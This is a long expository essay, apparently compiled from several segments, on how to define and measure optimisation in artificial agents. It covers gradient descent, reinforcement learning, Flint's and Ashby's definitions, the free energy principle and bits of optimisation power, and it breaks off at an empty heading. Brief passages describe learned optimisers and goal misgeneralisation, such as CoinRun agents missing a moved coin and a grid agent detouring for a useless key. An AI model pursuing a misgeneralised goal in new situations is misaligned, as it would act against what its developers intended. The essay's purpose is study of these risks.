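# Theories of optimisation as a basis for understanding artificial agents

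## What does it mean to call a system an optimiser?

Optimisation, in mathematics and engineering, means finding the best available option by some measure of what is good. Researchers who study artificial agents use the word more widely, for whatever lets a person, an animal or a program reliably steer the world towards particular outcomes. A strong chess program steers the game towards a win whatever its opponent plays. A team of builders turns a heap of bricks into a building, and rebuilds a wall if somebody knocks it down. An optimiser, in this wider sense, is the part of the world responsible for such a result, and researchers disagree about what makes something responsible. The question now has practical importance because AI systems browse the web, write and run code and carry out long projects, often in circumstances that nobody tested beforehand.

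### The textbook problem

In mathematics, an optimisation problem has a variable to choose, a feasible set of values it may take, and an objective, a rule that scores or ranks outcomes. A solution is a feasible value that no other feasible value beats. *Convex Optimization*, a course by Boyd and Vandenberghe, describes the basic idea as "say what you want, not how to get it". In its examples, the variable is a set of trades, the position of an aeroplane's control surfaces, or the parameters of a statistical model. For the model, the objective is its error on observed data plus a penalty for complexity.

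Computing the square root of two fits this format. The task is to find the non-negative number x that minimises the score (x² − 2)². The solution is √2, where the score is zero, because the score is positive everywhere else. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, uses this objective to illustrate gradient descent, the family of methods that trains most neural networks. The computer starts from a guess, works out which way the score falls and how steeply (the gradient), takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. At a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so with a step size of one thousandth the next guess is 1.004, and within several hundred steps the guess reaches 1.414 to three decimal places. Each step uses only the slope at the current guess. If negative numbers are allowed and the computer starts from −1, the same procedure ends at −√2. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that local methods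 like this can handle very large problems but give no information about how far their answer is from the best one.

The textbook definition doesn't settle which physical things optimise, because it concerns a problem and its answer, and an answer can be produced in many ways. One program may reach 1.414 by gradient descent while another prints a constant that somebody typed in. An observer can also find an objective that almost any behaviour maximises. Boyd and Vandenberghe list people maximising expected utility, organisms maximising reproductive success and electric currents minimising total power, and call the first two "very crude models" that nonetheless often work very well. But every object perfectly maximises an objective that assigns 1 to exactly what the object does and 0 to anything else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk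 et al., 2019) makes this point about bricks and bottle caps. A useful definition therefore has to require more than the existence of an objective that fits the behaviour.

### Training, the trained network and the agent

In machine learning, "optimiser" can refer to a training process, the network it produces, or that network acting in an environment. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

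Training is optimisation in the textbook sense. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training searches for parameters that score well. In the first stage of training a language model, the score measures how well the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human writing, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to improve that score.

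Once training stops adjusting a network, the network is a fixed formula that turns inputs into outputs. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised *to do* from what it optimises *for*, if it optimises for anything. Training pushes an image classifier towards low error, but the finished classifier generally does not search for anything when it labels a picture. It is an empirical question whether training sometimes produces a learned optimiser, a network that runs a search of its own.

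When the network is connected to a browser, a robot or a game, its output changes the environment, which then supplies its next input. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems for this kind of loop. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action using a policy, a rule that may be random. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The training objective is to maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted so that they count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with a discount of one per cent a step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so quicker routes score slightly higher.

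The same vocabulary applies to language models. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model as the policy, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training samples answers from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the model along the gradient of expected reward, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually drop the discount because they are improving the completed answer rather than individual tokens.

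Textbook phrasing can obscure whether the agent or the learning algorithm is doing the optimising. Murphy writes that the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward, but in Murphy's diagram a separate learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters, on a slower time scale than the agent's actions. Once training ends, the reward plays no further part in the network's computation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, warns against assuming that a system trained on a reward will seek that reward in deployment, since it often does not.

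### Counting in bits

Several theories of optimisation take their units from information theory, where the basic quantity is surprise. An event of probability p has −log₂ p bits of surprise, so either result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit.

Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity is by averaging the surprise of its outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits of surprise and tails carries 3.32, so the average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.47 bits. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

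Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one quantity by observing another. Suppose a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss but gets it wrong one time in ten. Hearing the report reduces the listener's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information between the toss and the report is 0.53 bits; it would be zero if the witness guessed at random.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, but a gambler believes it is fair. The gambler's surprise averages 1 bit per toss, compared with 0.47 bits for someone who knows the coin's bias, and the divergence is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the coin is fair and the gambler expects nine heads in ten, the divergence is 0.74 bits. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the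 ordinary sense, because swapping the distributions can change the result. The example of the listener also gives 0.53 bits because mutual information equals the average divergence of the listener's beliefs after the report from those before it. Levine describes the first stage of language-model training in the same terms, as reducing the divergence between human writing and the model's predictions.

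### The cases that definitions have to sort

Arguments about what counts as an optimiser tend to rely on a few simple examples, such as a ball in a valley. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and returns there after a push, though nothing in it resembles an aim.

*Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018), which owes much to Abram Demski, argues that a system isn't an optimiser just because its presence makes some objective score much higher. A bottle cap would meet that definition, since water stays in a capped bottle far more reliably than in an open one. Filan thinks the cap plainly should not count, because it is a rigid object that somebody else designed for the purpose. Filan also gives the example of the human liver, which has more moving parts. Removing it would reduce its owner's bank balance, but nobody would say that the liver is optimising the bank balance.

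A thermostat at least responds to the temperature it affects, switching on the heating when the room is too cold. Levine proposes testing it by wiring its output to an air conditioner. When the temperature drops, the thermostat then switches on the cooling, which lowers the temperature further. It keeps the room at the set temperature only while the machinery around it stays as the installer left it.

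A classic chess program examines many possible sequences of moves and picks the one that leads to the best-scoring positions. This is a real search, and the program carries it out anew in every game. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contrasts this repeated search with the one-time effort of the people who programmed Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

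The newest and least understood case is the language-model agent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a small example in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a square grid with walls, between 7 and 15 cells a side, and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. The network is a policy over tokens, and because its output moves a marker on the grid, it is also a policy over moves.

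### Rival answers

Five proposals about what makes something an optimiser have shaped the debate.

- Tendency: a system optimises if it moves towards a small set of states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. This is Flint's answer.
- Improbability of outcome: a system optimises to the extent that it produces results which rank high on an objective and would rarely come about without it. Yudkowsky's measure, in bits, takes this line.
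- Best predictive description: a system is an optimiser if assuming that it pursues an objective predicts its behaviour better than any comparably simple account of its mechanism.
- Utility maximisation: an optimiser chooses whatever has the highest expected score on a utility function, which is an objective that gives numbers whose differences matter.
- Internal search: an optimiser looks through possible outputs or plans, inside itself, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues define the word this way.

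The proposals differ in what they classify. Flint's applies to an optimising system, which includes both the object that changes and whatever changes it, so the ball and valley together qualify. The ball and the thermostat are not optimisers under the definition based on internal search.

Theorists disagree more deeply about whether optimising is a fact about a system or about the observer's best way of describing it. Yudkowsky accepts that the predictive usefulness of calling something an optimiser depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human as moving parts without mentioning wants. Filan objects that a definition based on predictive usefulness fails once someone has a program's source code and can compute what it will do. Filan would prefer a definition that lets an engineer tell whether a program optimises by inspecting it rather than running it, because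 a large part of the definition's purpose is to avoid having to run dangerous optimisers.

Dovetail Research, a group that treats defining optimisation as one of its core research problems, reports in *Defining optimization* that there is no currently accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". Altair, in *About this wiki*, asks readers to take the group's statements about optimisation as opinion, but Filan agrees with this one. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan reported knowing of nobody who had developed a definition that meets the post's demands. Dovetail is inclined to count the ball as an optimiser and to treat agents as the more interesting class.

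### Why the answer matters

Two systems can behave identically in every situation tested so far and differently in the next one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for the doors or for the red objects, and its behaviour in training is equally consistent with either.

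Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a real case with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level but missed the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the result and found that training agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level fixed the problem. Those agents collected the coin wherever it was placed.

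Both papers describe the failed agent as pursuing the wrong goal, but it may just as well have had a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles. Moving the coin can't distinguish these explanations. A level that ended on the left could, because an agent trying to reach the end would go left. The difference matters because habits fail when they no longer suit the situation, whereas an agent that pursues an outcome finds new means, which makes it more useful with the right objective and more dangerous with the wrong one.

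Arghal and colleagues ran a test on their grid-walking agent similar to the one CoinRun lacked. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and goal, and found no statistically significant change in performance. This counts against the agent relying on a crude habit such as "go right". The agent did make more mistakes on larger grids and among more walls, but these may only reflect the limits of its ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) argue for distinguishing ability from goal-directedness, and measure how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal.

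A useless key affected the agent's behaviour more than any rotation did. In grids with a key but no door to open, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without the key (71% against 76%), but with only about a hundred pairs of runs, that difference is too small to be reliable. The instructions explained what keys and doors do, so the agent may have assumed the key was part of the task, or it may have a habit of collecting keys, learned from text in which keys are worth having.

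## Can optimisation be defined by where a system tends to end up?

A ball released anywhere in a valley comes to rest at the bottom. Some theories of optimisation are based only on where a system ends up, how wide a range of starting points lead there, and whether a push along the way changes the result, regardless of what happens inside the system. The approach dates from the Second World War, when work on anti-aircraft fire led a few researchers to ask whether a machine could have a purpose.

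### Purpose as feedback

According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as negative feedback, in which a system's distance from its goal controls its next action so as to reduce that distance.

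In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used this idea to identify machines that have a purpose of their own. A target-seeking torpedo has one, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement heads for no final condition. A gun does not either, because it can just as well be fired at random. They judged machines and animals alike by their inputs and outputs, and graded them by the predictions they make. An amoeba only follows a stimulus, while a cat predicts the path of a mouse and runs to where it is about to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

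"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admits that this is vague. It uses feedback to make the idea more precise, and suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback. But it also describes a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim, and classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Later definitions have the same trouble with programs that compute an answer in one go.

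*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) uses stability instead. Ashby draws the possible states of a system as a map, with lines showing how the system moves from each state. For a ball on a corrugated surface, the lines spread out from every ridge and converge on every trough. A line is stable within a region if it never leaves that region. A thermostat set to 37°C and heated to 40°C might stay between 36°C and 40°C from then on, whereas a thermostat with one component reversed has no such limit. Ashby calls any stable system "goal-seeking", even a pendulum, which always swings back towards the centre.

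Ashby also argues that stability belongs to a whole system rather than to any of its parts. In a gas thermostat, the temperature changes the size of a capsule, which moves a lever, which turns a tap. The tap alters the flow of gas, which alters the flame, and the flame changes the temperature. Reversing one of these six links will probably make the thermostat amplify temperature changes instead of correcting them, so a designer who has settled five of the six still doesn't know whether the device will be stable. Two stable systems can become unstable when connected, and two unstable ones can form a stable whole.

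### Flint's definition

Flint's definition of an optimising system, in *The ground of optimization*, has four parts.

- The configuration space is the set of all states the system could be in. Flint includes whatever does the work as well as whatever changes, so for a running program the states are arrangements of the atoms in the computer.
- The basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system heads for its target.
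- The target set is the smaller set of states, inside the basin, where it tends to end up.
- Persistence means that the system still heads for the same target set after something disturbs it.

A critical review published beneath the essay points out that mathematicians have long called such a target set an attractor, and that the fourth part follows from the others. A system that is pushed but stays inside the basin still reaches the target, because the basin is by definition the set of states from which it does so. Persistence therefore depends on the basin's size and the directions in which it extends.

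Flint describes optimising systems along three dimensions. One is robustness, which covers how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A self-driving car still reaches its destination if somebody moves it elsewhere on the road, but not if they scramble the memory that holds its code.

Duality is the extent to which an observer can separate the part of a system that optimises from the part that it changes. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it carries, but a tree growing to its full height is hard to divide in this way. Its DNA is hard to single out as the part that optimises, because every cell has a copy and no copy can do anything without the machinery of the cell and the rest of the tree.

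A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target and leave it just as good at getting there. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else. No such change makes a ball roll to a different part of the valley, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once. Flint suggests that retargetable systems come close to what people mean by an agent.

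### Overwriting the square root of two

Flint's first example is the program that computes √2 by gradient descent. While it runs, Flint uses a debugger to overwrite the current guess. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if altered this way, but this one converges again and, given enough time, outputs exactly the same digits as it would have without the change.

Flint's step size of 0.001 would require many steps, so this example uses 0.05. Each step subtracts 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2) from the guess x. Starting from 1, the program produces 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393. Suppose somebody now replaces 1.393 with another number.

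| Replacement | Next guesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, 1.413 | settles at √2 |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393, −1.410, −1.413 | settles at −√2 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −54,000 | grows without limit |

Changing the guess to 2 does no harm. At 3 the slope is 84, so the program subtracts 4.2, which makes the guess negative and leads it to the negative root. At 4 the program overshoots so far that each guess is worse than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in machines that overcorrect, and compared it to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their mouths.

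Flint says the basin is every number the computer can represent, but the true basin is smaller. With Flint's smaller step, the failures start further out, but a guess of 20 still leads to −√2 and a guess of 30 still diverges. This isn't a problem for the definition, because Flint accepts that every basin has an edge, but it shows that somebody has to work out where the edge is, even for a few lines of code.

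### Balls, robots, billiards and a satellite

A ball in a valley recovers from changes to its position or speed. It can't get past a barrier across the slope, and it stops rolling if somebody reshapes it into a cube. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the system of valley, ball and robot withstands more kinds of disturbance than the valley and ball alone. The larger system is also fragile in new ways, because one flipped bit could disable the robot, and one reversed sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point it can find. Flint concludes that systems optimise to different degrees, with no sharp line between those that do and those that don't.

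Flint gives moving billiard balls as an example of a system that does not optimise. If somebody moves one ball while the others are still rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite does not optimise either, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a push.

### The bottle cap

The bottle cap in Filan's example keeps water in a bottle, but it clearly isn't an optimiser. Ashby's notion of stability would count it as one, since the water never leaves the bottle. Flint's definition excludes it because the basin, the set of states from which the system reaches its target, must be larger than the target set. Here the two are the same size, because the water ends up inside only if it is already inside, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out.

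Flint draws the basin tightly, but a wider one that included water elsewhere in the room would give the same result for an ordinary cap, because that water still wouldn't go into the bottle. If the cap were made of a material that let molecules pass inwards only, the water would go in, and the bottle, cap and room would qualify. So the water's behaviour determines whether the system qualifies, provided that the observer considers starting states outside the target.

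A harder case is a machine that can stop people from moving the pieces on a chessboard but can't put them back. Like the bottle cap, it has a target set as large as its basin, although guarding the board may take great skill. The best reply is to include more of the room in the description of the system. A hand reaching for the board is then a disturbance, and the machine restores a state in which no hand is near. A comment on *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* imagines a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle despite human efforts to remove it. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances.

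Filan's other counterexample was the liver, without which its owner could not earn money. Flint says that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, since the person overcomes many obstacles to a higher bank balance. Flint compares asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimising to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This removes the counterexample but gives up what Filan wanted, a way to inspect one component, such as a trained network, and tell whether it optimises.

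### Who chooses the states and the target?

The billiard table is a less clear case than Flint suggests. If the target set is every state in which all the balls are at rest, friction brings the table into that set from any starting motion, even if someone moves a ball along the way. Flint counts speed as part of the state when discussing the valley, so there is no obvious reason to leave it out here. Likewise, atmospheric drag pulls a satellite in low orbit towards the ground over years. Whether these systems optimise depends on which target set the observer chooses, and the definition gives no rule for choosing one.

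A cooling metal bar raises the same problem. Its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern, and does so again if somebody reheats part of it. Flint discusses a larger case, the universe drifting towards disorder, and rejects it because disordered states make up nearly all the possible states, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin. That is right if one counts arrangements of atoms, but if one counts patterns of temperature, the even pattern is only one of a vast number, and the bar counts as an excellent optimiser.

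An observer can also enlarge the basin by adding to any program a 64-bit memory register that the program never uses but resets to zero at every step. This multiplies the number of starting states by 2⁶⁴ and adds no target states, but the program is no better at anything. One could require the simplest adequate description of the system, but two observers may disagree about which that is, and nobody has proved that their answers must be close. The word *smaller* is also unclear when there are infinitely many states. As *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* notes, a square-root program may narrow all the positive numbers to a short interval around the root, but by the standard way of comparing infinite sets, the interval has just as many points. The usual remedy is to weight states by probability, which is also how theorists measure optimisation in bits.

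The definition also excludes some methods that people ordinarily call optimisation. A program can minimise some functions by working out the formula for the slope, setting it to zero and solving with algebra, but if somebody corrupts a number halfway through, the error carries on to the end. Flint has conceded the mismatch with ordinary usage and replied that the aim was to capture processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite interference. The solver would qualify if its output register were treated as the system, because the register ends up holding the right answer whatever it held before. But so would a program that repeatedly writes 1.414 into the register because somebody typed that number in, and the definition would not distinguish that program from gradient descent.

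The most basic objection comes from physics. Flint defines an optimising system as physically closed, and the entropy of a closed system does not fall. The microscopic laws are also reversible, so two different starting states never merge into one. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* describes optimisation as a loss of uncertainty about which state a system is in, and concludes for these reasons that it cannot happen globally. A ball rolling in a valley settles because friction turns its motion into heat; without friction, it would roll back and forth forever. The information about where the ball began remains, in scrambled form, in the motion of atoms in the ground.

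Flint suggests two amendments, an external source of power or a time limit on the tendency. These address the fact that every machine eventually runs down, but not reversibility. The definition can accommodate reversibility if only part of the system, such as the position of the ball, has to narrow towards a target, while differences between starting states persist in the rest. Flint's informal statement already allows this by referring to "some part of the universe", but the observer then has to specify which part.

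### Moving up an ordering

Altair, in a *Draft* introduction to the subject, makes the observer's choice explicit. The observer supplies an ordering of the states, which need not reflect anyone's preferences, and optimisation occurs when the system's state moves up that ordering over time. The ordering must compare any two states, though it may rank them equal, and if A ranks below B and B below C, then A must rank below C. It doesn't measure how much better one state is than another, so it requires less information than a utility function.

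Altair's examples are set on an imaginary planet. Probes that land in a crater roll downhill, and the ordering ranks lower positions above higher ones. A rocket carries samples back to Earth, and the ordering for the rocket ranks every state with the samples safely on Earth above all others. This ordering ignores what a state will lead to, so samples in a working rocket rank no higher than samples lost in an explosion. By this standard, the rocket makes no progress until it arrives.

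An ordering suits goals that have no end point, such as increasing a bank balance, which can always be higher. Flint acknowledges that this case has no fixed target, only a continuous gradient. However, a system can move up an ordering by luck. Someone who tosses three coins twice and gets more heads the second time has moved up the ordering by number of heads, without any tendency to do so again. Altair leaves robustness for separate treatment. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a short statement of the same approach, adds that an ordering alone can't in general show which of two systems optimises more strongly, and that this comparison typically requires a probability measure or a utility function.

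Altair also recognises that an observer could cheat by watching a system, ranking its states in the order in which they occurred, and then declaring it a powerful optimiser. Without some restriction on the ordering, every system that never repeats a state would count as a powerful optimiser. Altair regards this problem as important but solved, and refers readers to another draft.

When a reader objected that a solar flare would probably count as optimisation, Altair accepted this. Altair sees optimisation as a broad category that includes balls rolling into basins, and agents as a special kind of optimiser. Altair thinks the really dangerous AI systems will be agents, but wants to understand the general class before the complicated subclass, and suspects that arguments about agents would be clearer if everyone first agreed on a framework for optimisation.

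The reviewer of Flint's essay doubts that the general class of optimisers will help much with the dangers of AI. The reviewer argues that an agent is an optimiser that also learns, so it can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. On this view, a theory of optimisation without learning would group AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies. This seems right about danger, but it doesn't rule out Altair's strategy, since a theory of agents could add learning to an account of optimisation that already works.

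### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes the most general claim of this type. His free energy principle holds that anything that persists as a distinct thing, from a cell to a brain, behaves as if it were minimising the surprise of what it senses. As *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) summarises the biological idea, an organism must stay within a narrow range of states to live, and any departure counts as surprise. It can reduce surprise through perception, by changing its model to fit the world, or through action, by changing the world to fit its model.

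Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. Feeling warm is much less surprising than feeling cold, so an animal that reduces surprise moves towards a fire. The model also serves as a goal, because it assigns high probability to the states in which the animal survives.

An organism usually can't calculate surprise exactly, since that would mean adding up every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate:

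F = −log₂ p(o) + KL(q ‖ p(· | o))

Here o is what the organism senses, p is its model, and q is its current belief about the causes of what it senses. The KL term measures how far q is from the belief that the model and the evidence jointly support. This term is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. The organism can reduce the KL term by improving its beliefs, and it can change surprise by acting to change o.

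In Altair's terms, the principle supplies the ordering, with states ranked higher the more probable they are for that system in the long run. The observer then doesn't have to choose an ordering, but this is close to the cheat that Altair describes, because the ranking comes from the system's own behaviour. A stone, for example, scores very well because it spends its time in states typical of stones.

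Critics ask why, if animals minimise surprise, they don't all sit in a dark, quiet room. The standard answer is that an animal's model leads it to expect food and company, so the room would soon become surprising. That works, but anyone free to adjust the model in this way can explain any behaviour. Kapelko's version is even more flexible, since it includes curiosity, which leads agents to seek out situations where their model predicts badly. Kapelko reports finding no common instrumental goal, such as acquiring resources, that the framework can't describe, and counts this in its favour, but it could equally mean that the framework rules out very little. Friston has accepted that the principle can't be falsified, and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which scientists test only through particular models built on it.

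Other critics think the principle covers too little. Its usual derivation assumes that the system has settled into a statistical steady state. It also assumes a boundary between inside and outside such that, once the state of the boundary is known, neither side carries further information about the other. An animal that grows, ages and dies does not obviously meet the first assumption. Friston and colleagues have since restated the principle for whole paths through time, which removes the need for a steady state but still assumes the boundary.

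## How can the amount of optimisation be measured?

A ranking of states shows whether a system has moved to a better state, but the rank it reaches is a poor guide to how much optimisation took place, because coming second out of eight is far easier than coming second out of eight million. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore uses the proportion of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, where a smaller proportion means more optimisation. Most later proposals try to fix problems with this measure.

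### Bits of optimisation

Suppose a system could end in any of N outcomes, which an observer has ranked from worst to best, and it ends in outcome x. Its optimisation power in bits is

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / N)

If x is the second best of eight outcomes, two are at least as good, counting x itself, so x scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores zero. A result that one random try in a million would match scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the proportions soon become tiny. Somebody shuffling the letters of a book, for example, would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets scores be added across unrelated tasks. If a system gets into the top quarter in one task and the top eighth in another, random tries would do as well at both one time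 in 32, so the combined score is 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits and 3 bits.

Counting treats every outcome as equally likely, and it breaks down when there are infinitely many. The general version uses a default distribution p, the probabilities of outcomes if no optimiser were at work:

OP(x) = −log₂ p(outcomes at least as good as x)

Two bits now means the default had a one in four chance of doing at least this well. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposals, extends the measure to actions by averaging the score over the outcomes an action might produce.

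Statisticians use a quantity of the same form as Yudkowsky's score. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if some hypothesis and its background assumptions are true. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting p-values into bits with −log₂ p. On this scale, the conventional threshold of 0.05 is only 4.3 bits, barely more surprising than four heads in a row. Yudkowsky's score is this quantity with "no optimiser is at work" as the hypothesis and "good" in place of "extreme", and it shares several of the p-value's problems.

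### Keeping the best of sixteen

A simple optimiser draws several outcomes at random from the default distribution and keeps the best. An example is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one.

Let u be the default probability of doing at least as well as a single random draw. If no two outcomes tie, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since one draw in ten lands in the top tenth, one in a hundred in the top hundredth, and so on. The score is −ln u, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). It exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, so it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat.

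The best of sixteen draws has the highest score, so it corresponds to the last of sixteen bulbs to fail. On average, the first bulb fails after a sixteenth of a year, the second after another fifteenth, and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for a full year. The average total is the harmonic number H(16) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16, or about 3.38 years, which corresponds to 3.38 nats or 4.9 bits.

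One can also ask how far the procedure moves the distribution of outcomes, using KL divergence. Let v = 1 − u be a draw's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Under the default, v has a constant density of 1. All n draws fall below v with probability vⁿ, so the best of them has density n vⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities, ln n + (n − 1) ln v, taken over the best draws. For those draws ln v averages −1/n, which gives

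KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For sixteen draws, the divergence is 1.84 nats, or 2.6 bits. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives the formula using the same reduction to exponential variables as in the bulb example. Researchers who experiment with reward models often use this divergence to measure optimisation pressure.

| Draws | Average score (bits) | KL divergence from default (bits) |
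|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 8.52 |

A single random draw involves no selection, yet it scores 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) on average. Zero on Yudkowsky's scale represents the worst possible outcome rather than the absence of optimisation, so any better outcome gets a positive score. One random draw in sixteen scores 4 bits or more. Adding up scores over many trials makes the problem worse, because ten random draws total 14.4 bits on average without any optimisation. The total is meaningful only when compared with the total expected by chance over the same number of trials.

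The KL divergence is zero when there is no optimisation, but it does not distinguish a shift towards better outcomes from a shift towards worse ones. A program that keeps the worst of sixteen draws has the same divergence as one that keeps the best, 2.6 bits, but its average score on Yudkowsky's measure is only 0.09 bits.

Ties change both figures. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound when there are finitely many possible answers. In one example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward model prefers 1. The divergence never exceeds 1 bit, because selection can at most make the answer 1 certain, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of draws, n, increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the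 probability of the most likely answer. The formula is therefore safe to use for long answers that the model would almost never write twice, but not for multiple choice.

### Value, difficulty and cost

*How to measure optimisation power* objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI whose solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than a human's, but is only slightly better, is nothing to fear. A reader replied that the small improvement is due to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, then 1 bit is enough to reach that level and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. That seems right, but it means that the number of bits alone isn't enough to infer benefit or danger.

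With more knowledge of the default distribution, one can at least put an upper limit on the benefit. If scores under the default follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Mroueh's results imply that no method of selection can raise the average score by more than σ√(2 KL), with the divergence in nats. For the best of sixteen draws, the limit is 1.92σ and the actual gain is 1.77σ. Because of the square root, doubling the limit takes four times the divergence.

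A problem's difficulty is also separate from how improbable its solution is. Finding the number that must be added to 17 to make 40 is trivial, but finding values that make a complicated logical formula true can be too hard for the best known algorithms. Another reader of *How to measure optimisation power* pointed out that the two problems can be chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator that solves the first problem then gets the same score as a machine that can solve any logical puzzle.

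The number of bits also doesn't measure physical effort. A comment on John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) compares typing a hundred digits of one's choice with becoming a trillionaire. Typing the digits selects one of 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, which is 332 bits. Becoming a trillionaire, with wealth counted in whole dollars, selects one of about 10¹² possibilities, which is 40 bits. The same commenter imagines placing ten heavy rocks in a wall of a hundred pigeonholes. Filling the bottom row and filling the top row both score 44 bits, but the top row takes much more lifting.

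Wentworth replied that lifting uses energy that could have improved something elsewhere, so a description that included the rest of the world would account for that loss. The commenter was not persuaded, because the same energy could turn either one huge stone die or a thousand small dice to chosen faces, and the thousand dice would score far higher. Including the rest of the world does account for other uses of the energy, but it doesn't make improbability a measure of effort.

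There is a similar dispute about computation. One critic complained that exhaustive search, which tries every option, gets the maximum score. The reply was that the score applies to a particular program on a particular machine, so an AI that has a year to act but spends it all searching and produces nothing scores zero. The critic then objected that the same search would score differently if it ran for ten minutes or ten years. Both are right, so anyone comparing algorithms must fix the time and hardware beforehand. In the best-of-n example, going from 16 draws to 1,000 takes about sixty times as much computation and adds only 6 bits.

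### What would have happened otherwise?

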